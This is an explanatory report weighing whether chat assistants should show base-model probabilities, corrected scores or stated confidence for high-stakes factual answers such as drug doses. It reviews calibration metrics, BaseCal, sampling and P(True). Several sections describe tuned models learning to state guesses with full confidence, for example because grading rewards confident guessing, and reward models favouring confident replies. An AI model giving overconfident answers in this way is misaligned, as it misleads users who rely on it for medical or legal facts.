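# Should AI assistants show base-model probabilities on high-stakes factual questions?

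## What a model's confidence is and how fine-tuning changes it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. When the text is a question, one can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give one answer rather than another. In many models, the probabilities track accuracy fairly well before the developer turns the model into an assistant, and less well afterwards. Chat assistants do not normally show these probabilities to users. Whether they should, and which version of the model the probabilities should come from, are open questions.

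Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, and the assistant gives a single dose with no qualification. Suppose also that the base model, which the developer fine-tuned to make the assistant, would put about 60% of its probability on that dose and divide the rest among other doses. If the 60% is reliable, about four in ten answers of this kind are wrong, and the parent would presumably want to know that before giving the medicine.

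The base model is the language model after its long initial training on text. Developers train it further to make the tuned assistant, the model that users talk to. There are four positions on whether the assistant in the example should show a second figure beside its answer. The first is that it should show the base model's probability. The second is that it should show a corrected score, a confidence figure that the developer gets by adjusting a model's raw probabilities after training. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one fitted number. The third position is that the developer should train the assistant to state its own confidence, in a number or in words, as part of the answer. The fourth is that the assistant should show no number, and should decline, refer the user to a professional or cite sources when it may be wrong.

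The dispute matters most for high-stakes factual questions, which have a checkable answer and could seriously harm the user if answered wrongly. One example is the correct dose of a drug, which a pharmacist can look up and which can injure a patient if wrong. Another is whether a court decision that a lawyer means to cite exists. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list wrong dosages and invented case citations among the known failures of language models, and say the real danger is that they come without warning. The harm can also be financial. When the British consumer organisation Which? put travel questions to chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot wrongly replied that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. The definition excludes advice on whether to sue, or an essay with fifty claims,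 because neither has a single checkable answer that could be given a probability.

### Token probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to a token coming next, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Longer answers get smaller products whatever their quality, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, which here is about 0.88. This mean is not the probability of any particular event.

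The same answer to an open question can take many forms, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" each have their own probability. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the entire answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ask a model each question fifty times, group the replies by meaning, mostly with the help of a second language model, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If thirty of the fifty replies name the same dose, in whatever words, the confidence is 60%.

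A display would need a score for the assistant's answer, computed from the probabilities that the base model gives to that answer. This report calls that score base-model confidence. The assistant and the base model will often have the same top answer, and then it doesn't matter whose answer is scored. In a disagreement case, their top answers differ. The display might then show 10% beside the assistant's dose while the base model gives 60% to a dose that the user never sees.

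The two models differ in how developers train them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests with good responses, and preference training, where people or other models compare responses and the training makes the preferred ones more likely. Forms of preference training include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

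### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so a user who sees one answer cannot tell how well calibrated the model is. For example, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while answers to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

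The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and zero, and each has a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.10. If all 200 answers were labelled "65%" instead, the ECE would be zero, because 130 of the 200 are right, but the label would not help a user judge which answers are more likely to be right.

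So a low ECE is not enough, and two further measures help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0; lower is better. Discrimination is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their calibration. Researchers commonly measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Here are the same 200 answers under three sets of labels:

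| Labels on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the model's own) | 0.10 | 0.2450 | 0.55 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% (matching the accuracy) | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.55 |

The uninformative label beats the model's own figures on both ECE and the Brier score, which heavily penalises the overconfident 90%. Only AUROC shows that the uninformative label loses the model's limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The matched labels do at least as well as either alternative on every measure, but they discriminate no better than the model's own figures, because relabelling the groups did not change their order. Their AUROC of 0.55 is also very weak, and a user who double-checked only the less confident group would miss 30 of the 70 errors. Results based on ECE alone therefore deserve some suspicion, and *Truth in Contrast*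 (2026), which tests factual confidence in both base and tuned models, pairs it with the Brier score and AUROC for this reason. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

### How post-training changes the figures

Much of the interest in base-model probabilities goes back to a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer option, A to D, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic and professional subjects. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often those in each group were correct. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right. After post-training, the match was much poorer, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".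 A drop in accuracy does not explain the change, because the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

That test covered one model on one kind of task, and developers have not regularly repeated it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers have tested some smaller open models. For example, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE between 0.017 and 0.097 for five base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for their tuned counterparts.

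Why should next-word training produce calibrated probabilities in the first place? The answer lies in how pre-training scores a prediction. The penalty, known as log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage the word "ten" comes next 60% of the time and "twenty" 40% of the time, and the model gives "ten" a probability q. Its average loss is

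−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to about 0.67 at q = 0.6, 0.98 at q = 0.9, and 1.85 at q = 0.99, because confident misses are penalized so heavily. The minimum is at exactly q = 0.6. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting the true frequencies gives the best expected score, as it does here.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this argument from single tokens to whole answers. If a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its log loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its answers exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pre-training finds improvements that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven for real models.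 It also requires that the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed. That seems reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a problem that takes several steps of reasoning.

Preference training does not push the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies in this way. In the example of "ten" and "twenty", suppose the trainer gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model replies "ten" with probability q, and "ten" is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is therefore always to give the likelier answer, and a model that follows it has a token probability of 100% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Training on pairs of responses has a similar effect, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between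 the preferred and the rejected response widens. Huang and colleagues argue that standard preference objectives put no limit on this gap, even where the model has no good grounds for its answer.

Ordinary grading also rewards confident guessing. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets none, a model scores 0.6 points on average by stating the 60% dose as fact and zero by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the persistence of confident errors after post-training largely to benchmarks that score this way.

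The tuned assistant may still have the same information about the drug, but its token probability is closer to the chance that it will give an answer than to the chance that the answer is correct. A pharmacist who thinks one dose is 80% likely to be correct, and who must name a single dose, will name that one 100% of the time, even though the chance that it is correct is still 80%. A high token probability in a tuned assistant likewise partly reflects a decision about how to reply, so it can be misleading when displayed as confidence, even if the decision is a good one.

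A base model's probability estimates how text of this sort would continue, not how likely a claim is to be true. The two often coincide, because people who write down a dose or a date mostly get it right, but they differ where many people repeat the same mistake. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that sets true answers against false but statistically appealing ones, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Post-training thus made GPT-4's answers more truthful on this benchmark, even though it damaged the model's calibration. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its privacy policy that the most likely next words in ChatGPT's responses are sometimes not the most accurate. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* records this passage as of March 2026.

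There may be a trade-off between calibration and avoiding false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents a mathematical argument that a calibrated model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. It describes post-training as a way to reduce them that also makes the model less calibrated. If so, restoring the base model's calibration to the assistant itself might lead to more false statements. Showing the base model's probability separately, beside the assistant's answer, would avoid that.

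It is less clear than the GPT-4 plots might suggest which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with two versions from the same family, one with instruction tuning only and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better. This fits the theory, since instruction tuning also uses log loss. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the reverse in LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, more so with machine-written examples, and RLHF then left it roughly unchanged. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, since Nakkiran's team grouped whole answers by meaning while Zhu's looked at single next tokens. Another likely reason is that log loss rewards calibration only on the training data,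 and a few thousand confident example answers written by someone else are a poor guide to how often this model will be right about drug doses. The safest reading is that preference training removes the incentive for calibrated probabilities, and that the effect on calibration then depends on the data and the method.

### What assistants show at the end of 2026

The main assistants show users almost nothing about the model's confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes links to sources as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The confidence labels and percentages in the study were mock-ups the researchers made themselves, including a chatbot reply about a medicine's side effects marked "85%" or "30%".

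The companies' own pages are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page current in late October 2026, advises users to verify important information, use the search tools and open the links. It includes the line "Confidence isn't reliability" and mentions no confidence figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from 21 September to 30 October 2026 cover GPT-6, personalised summaries of health data, and replies with built-in diagrams and calculators, but no confidence display. An interface that can put a working calculator inside an answer could presumably also show a percentage, so screen design is unlikely to be the obstacle.

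In May 2026, Google's help pages still listed a function for double-checking Gemini's responses. According to Google's 2024 description, the function runs a web search and highlights a statement in green if it finds similar content, or in orange if it finds content that probably differs. This is the closest thing to a reliability display in a major assistant, but the colours are based on agreement with web pages, not on the model's probabilities.

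The user's main clue is then the wording of the answer, which is often no help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, found that many answers were accurate. But where rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models gave one broad answer and left out the caveats needed to make it correct.

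A user can ask an assistant for a number. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, learned from a talk by the Apple researcher Sinead Williamson that a language model will assess its confidence in an answer on request. The assistant generates this stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not match the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated when its token probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

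## The case for showing the base model's probability

When an assistant writes that it is 90% sure, the percentage comes from the same training that may have made the answer sound too certain. The base model's probability is unaffected by that training and often tracks accuracy well on short factual questions. The developer can already obtain it.

A developer can use the base model's probability without first collecting questions with known answers. Calibrating an assistant in the ordinary way requires such questions, so that the developer can check the assistant's replies and fit a correction. For children's drug doses, or the housing law of one country, that means paying specialists to supply the answers, and perhaps paying them again when the model or the questions change. Skipping this step is useful in the fields where errors do the most harm, because they often have few questions with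 known answers.

The base model's probability may also avoid two biases that can inflate a tuned model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how confident six tuned models were that a proposed answer to a question was correct. Confidence was higher when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn of the conversation rather than the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true" and 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale. The paper also cites earlier work which found that reward models, which score replies during preference training, tended to favour confident replies whether or not they were correct. A base model has no assistant's turn and no reward model, so there is no obvious way for either bias to affect it.

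The base model's advantage in calibration is common enough that several groups of researchers have studied it, but it does not always hold. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the tuned model was better calibrated in three of eight pairs.

Most of these researchers want better confidence scores, which is different from wanting the public to see the base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced DACA, which uses the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions without an answer key to choose a temperature for the tuned model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison of how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also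 uses the questions on which the two models disagree, which DACA leaves out. These made up a median of 28.9% of the medical exam questions in its data. With any of these methods, the user would see a corrected score, and the developer would need the base model only while fitting the correction.

Few people, if any, seem to argue for showing base-model probabilities to the public, so the case has to be built from research done for other purposes. The best place to start is *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which comes closest to the proposal because it uses the base model to score the assistant's answer. The paper mentions that a good confidence score could alert users to possible errors, but it doesn't design a display or test one on people.

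### How BaseCal works

BaseCal comes in two versions. In BaseCal-ReEval, the assistant answers the question as usual, and the software then passes the question and the finished answer to the base model. The base model writes nothing. At each position in the answer it computes probabilities for the next token, and the software records the probability of the token that the assistant actually wrote there. The confidence is the average of the recorded probabilities. If x is the question and the answer consists of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, then

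confidence = (1/T) × Σ P_base(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over all T tokens. The assistant's answer stays as it was, so the user keeps whatever accuracy post-training added.

ReEval requires a full run of a second model for every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids this by estimating what the base model would have computed. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position. An output layer turns the hidden state into a raw score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and answers, collected the pairs of hidden states, and fitted a linear map from the assistant's states to the base model's.

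Let h_t be the assistant's hidden state just before token t, and g_t the base model's hidden state at the same place. The fitting looks for a matrix W and a vector b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the training questions:

(1/T) × Σ ‖W h_t + b − g_t‖²

From then on the software needs only the base model's output layer, U, and computes

confidence = (1/T) × Σ softmax(U(W h_t + b))[y_t]

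where the square brackets pick out the probability of the token that the assistant wrote. For most datasets the team used 10,000 training questions and never looked at the correct answers. That such a simple map works at all is informative. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy the calibration information, and that much of it remains in the assistant's internal states even when the assistant's own output probabilities no longer reflect it.

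### Results

The tests covered tuned models from three families, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Four of the five datasets require short written answers, and the fifth, MMLU, is multiple choice. Another language model graded the written answers, and its grade differed from the human one in 1 of the 100 cases the team checked by hand.

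The natural baseline is the same average taken over the assistant's own token probabilities. Against that baseline, ReEval reduced the average ECE by 55.65% and Proj reduced it by 49.78%. Averaged over the three models, the errors were as follows:

| Dataset | Assistant's own probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
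| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 |
| All five | 0.370 | 0.164 | 0.186 |

Both versions help on every dataset, but the remaining error varies widely. On MMLU and TriviaQA, it is low enough that showing the probability to users might be reasonable. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, ReEval still has an ECE of about 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the model, and temperature scaling with marked answers did much better. If most of the error is overconfidence, an ECE of 0.3 means that answers given a probability of 80% are right only about half the time. That would badly mislead a parent, though less badly than the assistant's own probabilities would.

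SQuAD may be an unfair test. Its questions refer to particular Wikipedia passages, but the prompt that Tan and colleagues publish leaves the passage out, so some questions probably had no clear answer as asked. Still, real users often leave out context, and a confidence display has to work for their questions too.

Larger models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5's own probabilities fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion. With ReEval it fell from 0.112 to 0.044, and with Proj from 0.139 to 0.050. This is encouraging for using the method on leading assistants, which are presumably larger still, but nobody outside the companies that make them can check whether the trend continues.

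The method also worked across different kinds of post-training. Olmo 2's developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, and Proj brought the ECE on TriviaQA to 0.058 after instruction tuning, 0.027 after DPO, and 0.031 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the assistant's own probabilities. When the team fitted the map on one set of written questions and tested it on another, the average ECE hardly changed. This is useful because a developer can't know in advance what people will ask.

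It is less clear how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, because Tan and colleagues report ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC. They show that answers above a given confidence, say 0.8, are more often right with Proj than with the assistant's own probabilities. But Proj gives lower probabilities overall, so fewer answers pass the threshold, and keeping fewer answers would raise accuracy even if Proj ranked them no better. A comparison that kept the same share of answers under both methods would have been more convincing.

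### Models that reason before answering

The leading assistants now often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and here the evidence turns against the base model. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, took five Qwen3 reasoning models and scored their output with the corresponding base models. They tried scoring the whole response, reasoning included, and scoring the final answer alone. As a comparison they drew 100 further responses from the reasoning model and measured how many agreed with the original answer. On TriviaQA they found:

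| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, whole response | 0.245 | 0.357 |
| Base model, final answer | 0.479 | 0.504 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.123 | 0.894 |

The calibration error here is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with BaseCal's figures. The AUROC results don't have this problem. They show that the base model's score for the final answer separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and that its score for the whole response tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

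On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five models solved about 91% of the problems, yet the base model's score for the final answer had a calibration error of 0.81. With accuracy that high, the base models must have given very low probability to answers that were usually right. Zollo and colleagues suggest that this happens because long reasoning is unfamiliar to a base model, and because the tuned models have become so much more capable that the base model's probabilities are no longer a good guide to whether their answers are right.

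Both studies used TriviaQA, with good results in one and bad results in the other, so the questions are unlikely to be the cause. Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers and put five examples in the prompt, while Zollo and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step. The models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, but it suggests that BaseCal's results apply to short answers given without much reasoning. Tan and colleagues say they did not test complex reasoning. For a simple question about a dose, a developer could have the assistant answer directly and score that answer, but this would lose any accuracy the reasoning adds.

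### What an average of token probabilities measures

Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. The arithmetic mean, which BaseCal uses, is 0.78, the geometric mean is 0.68, and the product is 0.15. If the token at 0.2 is the number of milligrams, the parent needs to know that token's probability, which a label of "78%" doesn't show.

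Longer answers make this worse. If the same doubtful number appears in a sentence of twenty tokens, and the other nineteen each have a probability of 0.95, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.91, even though the assistant is no more likely to be right. Even a very short answer can mislead. If the base model gives 0.6 to the number of milligrams and 0.98 to the unit after it, the average is 0.79, and the parent sees "79%" instead of the 60% that matters. The geometric mean is slightly better in these examples (0.88 for the long sentence and 0.77 for the short answer), but it has the same defect.

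Averaging token probabilities may explain part of the pattern in BaseCal's results. In an answer of one or two tokens, the average stays close to the probability of the token that decides whether the answer is right. In a longer name, the later tokens are often easy to predict from the first, even if the name is wrong. These later tokens keep the average high on datasets where the assistant is often wrong. Tan and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is consistent with a high ECE on hard questions, which suggests overconfidence.

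Another difficulty is that the base model scores each token given everything before it, including the assistant's mistakes. When an assistant explains its reasoning, a conclusion based on a false premise can therefore get a high probability. For example, an assistant might write, "The usual dose is 25 mg per kilogram, so a child of 20 kilograms needs 500 mg." If the correct rule is 15 mg per kilogram, the child should have 300 mg. But the base model may still give "500" a probability near 1, because it follows from the 25 mg rule and the child's weight. The uncertainty is about the 25, so a score for the final dose would miss it.

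### Why wording changes the score

Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them stops the easy tokens from covering for the doubtful one. The trouble is that the product depends heavily on how the assistant phrases the answer. Roughly speaking,

P(text) = P(claim) × P(wording, given the claim)

Suppose the base model is 90% sure that Paris is the capital of France, but would use a particular sentence to say so only 2% of the time. The probability of that sentence is 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8%. A shorter wording of the same claim might get 40%. A user who saw either figure would learn more about how the base model phrases things than about whether Paris is the capital. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) makes a related distinction for linguists between how likely a message is and whether a sentence expresses it grammatically.

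Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. If the right answer is "computer", a model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC". Because the total is fixed, each wording gets less, and a wrong option with only one natural wording can get a higher probability than "computer". They adjust each option's probability for how likely its wording is in that kind of task, regardless of the specific question. This improved accuracy for every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried. But the adjusted number is a score for ranking the options, so an assistant could not show it as the chance that an answer is right.

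Averaging reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove it. Tuned assistants often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure" and add headings, warnings and offers of further help. A base model may assign low probabilities to such phrases after a plain question, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the dose. BaseCal's tests largely avoid this because the prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly and examples of the style. A public assistant would have to score a short restatement of its answer or find a way to score the claim itself.

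### Scoring the claim by sampling

One way to score the claim is to sample many answers and group them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do. The display would then show the assistant's dose beside the share of the base model's samples that name the same dose. Grouping by meaning keeps the near-certain unit from inflating that share and a friendly opening sentence from reducing it.

The evidence for this approach is fairly strong. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Their calibration was similar whether they replied in a single word or a full sentence, as it should be if the method measures confidence in the claim and not in the wording.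 Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often.

These results concern the base model's most common answer. If the assistant prefers another dose, one can still compute the share of samples naming it, but the main tests do not show that this share is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect the method to fail on common misconceptions.

Sampling adds noise as well. With fifty samples and a true share of 60%, the standard error is

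√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

so two runs on the same question could easily give 53% and 67%. With ten samples the standard error is about 0.15. A display could round to the nearest ten or use broad bands, and it probably should, because a user who asks twice and sees two different percentages will reasonably wonder what they mean.

The developer also has to decide which answers count as the same. "300 mg" and "300 mg every four hours" give the same amount, but only the second gives an interval, which may be the dangerous part. A second language model can match answers well for trivia, where they are short and distinct. In medicine, the developer would have to set the matching rule more carefully, and the percentage would depend on that rule.

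### Asking the base model whether the answer is true

An approach that takes less compute is to show the base model the question and the assistant's answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this measure, which they called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends just before the choice. Because the measure is the probability of a single token, the answer's length no longer affects it directly, and the answer's wording should matter less.

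"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, mainly on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty worked examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and the largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50%. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further on short questions, but less on code and mathematics problems that need long solutions. The worked examples need correct labels, which slightly reduces the base model's main advantage, but twenty labelled examples per field is far fewer than the thousands that one might collect for ordinary calibration.

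At first glance, more recent results favor base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) on MMLU for six base models and their tuned versions. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.021 to 0.191 for the base models and from 0.113 to 0.655 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. The base model had the lower ECE in all six pairs.

But the team asked about all four options of each question, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that answered "25%" every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The smaller Gemma 3 base model has the lowest ECE in the study, 0.021, but its Brier score is 0.1882, so its P(True) was no more useful than writing "25%" beside every option. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a Brier score of 0.099, so its P(True) clearly helped distinguish right options from wrong ones. P(True) therefore seems to be useful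 only with a capable base model, and a low ECE on this test is weak evidence that a particular model is capable enough.

Reading the probability directly, instead of asking the model to write a percentage, also matters. When the same six base models wrote percentages, their ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. Base models have not been trained to report confidence, so a written "80%" is mostly a continuation of the text.

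Sampling and P(True) could complement each other in a display because they fail in different ways. Sampling goes wrong when the sampled answers are grouped poorly or when the base model would rarely produce the assistant's answer. P(True) can still provide an estimate for such an answer, much as a person may recognise a name they could not have recalled. Common misconceptions could still distort both measures.

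### Answers with several claims

Most of this evidence concerns questions with one short answer, but a reply about a child's medicine may give the dose, the interval, the daily maximum, two side effects and advice on when to call a doctor. A single percentage for the whole reply is hard to interpret. If the reply makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Showing 35% would make a mostly correct reply look worthless, while showing 90% would obscure the one error that such a reply contains on average.

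A developer could score each claim in a long answer separately. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) divides long answers into "atomic claims" that can be checked independently, and attaches a confidence to each. That paper trains the assistant to produce the figures, but a developer could divide answers the same way and have the base model score each claim. The title of *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, also suggests this approach.

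The software that divides the text into claims may still drop a condition, turning "300 mg unless the child has liver disease" into "300 mg". Claims also depend on one another. If the dose and the daily maximum both come from the same mistaken rule, they are wrong together, and two separate figures of 90% don't convey that. Sampling is hard to interpret because two long replies almost never contain the same set of claims. A claim that appears in only five of fifty samples may be doubtful, or it may be a detail that the other replies left out. P(True) handles omissions better, but Kadavath and colleagues saw weaker gains on long answers, and Tan and colleagues did not test them.

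A reply with ten percentages would be hard to read, and the least certain claim is not always the most dangerous. A display could mark only the claims that are both doubtful and important, but the base model's probability doesn't measure importance, so someone would have to judge that separately. For now, the proposal makes most sense for questions with one short, checkable answer.

### Cost and access

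ReEval roughly doubles the memory the provider needs for models, since the base model is as large as the assistant. Computing time increases by less, because a model can process the tokens of a finished answer in parallel but has to write a new answer one token at a time. P(True) requires similar resources, with a longer prompt if it includes twenty examples. Sampling requires writing fifty answers and grouping them, which Nakkiran and colleagues count among the obstacles to practical use. A provider could limit the extra computation by sampling only when a question looks medical or legal.

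Proj needs much less compute than ReEval. Each hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, so the matrix W has about 17 million entries, compared with eight billion parameters in the model. Apart from W, the software needs only the base model's output layer. However, Proj has a somewhat higher error than ReEval, and the developer must fit a new W each time they retrain the assistant.

If an assistant searches the web and finds the dose on a hospital's website, the base model needs the same page in its context before it scores the answer. Otherwise the score reflects only what the base model learned in pre-training, which may be out of date or may not include the dose. In that case, the display would show low confidence beside a well-sourced answer. Supplying the page is fairly easy, but the score will then largely reflect whether the answer matches the page, and only partly whether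 the page is right.

Access is the larger obstacle. Both versions of BaseCal need the base model's internal parameters, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out assistants available only through a company's interface. Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have published base models alongside the tuned versions in the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, so anyone can build the display for those. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so only they could add the figure to those assistants, and outsiders could not recompute it.

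An outside developer could score a closed assistant's answers with an open base model instead. Unrelated base models may carry useful information, since SupportCal (Luo and colleagues) uses several of them as second opinions on disagreement cases. But it still fits the final temperature to the assistant's own base model. With an unrelated model, the figure would measure how plausible the answer is according to a different and probably weaker system. On questions where the assistant is more accurate than that system, the display would often cast doubt on correct answers.

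## The case for a corrected score: temperature scaling and ensembles

A parent who sees "60%" beside a dose wants to know how often answers like this one are right, not whether the figure comes from the base model, the tuned assistant or a mixture of the two. If the assistant's own probabilities are too high by a predictable amount, the developer can measure the excess and remove it, and the result may be more accurate than the base model's probabilities. On this view, the base model is a useful source of information for the developer, but there is no special reason to show its probability to users.

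Base-model confidence also needs correcting, which strengthens the case for a corrected score. In tests by Tan and colleagues, its average ECE was above 0.26 on two of the five datasets. Developers can correct it with the same methods, so the first two positions are compatible. It is harder to find a correction that still works when users ask about something new.

### Temperature scaling

Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that design changes that reduced a network's classification errors often made its calibration worse. They proposed temperature scaling, which was the simplest and fastest of the remedies they compared and, to their surprise, often the most effective.

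If T is the temperature, the fitted number that divides the raw scores, and there are k options with raw scores z_1 to z_k, the probability of option i becomes

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all k options. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a question has four options with raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0:

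| Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 58% |
| 2 | 11% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 13% |
| 0 | 2% | 8% |

The ranking of the options stays the same at any temperature, so the assistant gives the same answer as before and keeps its accuracy.

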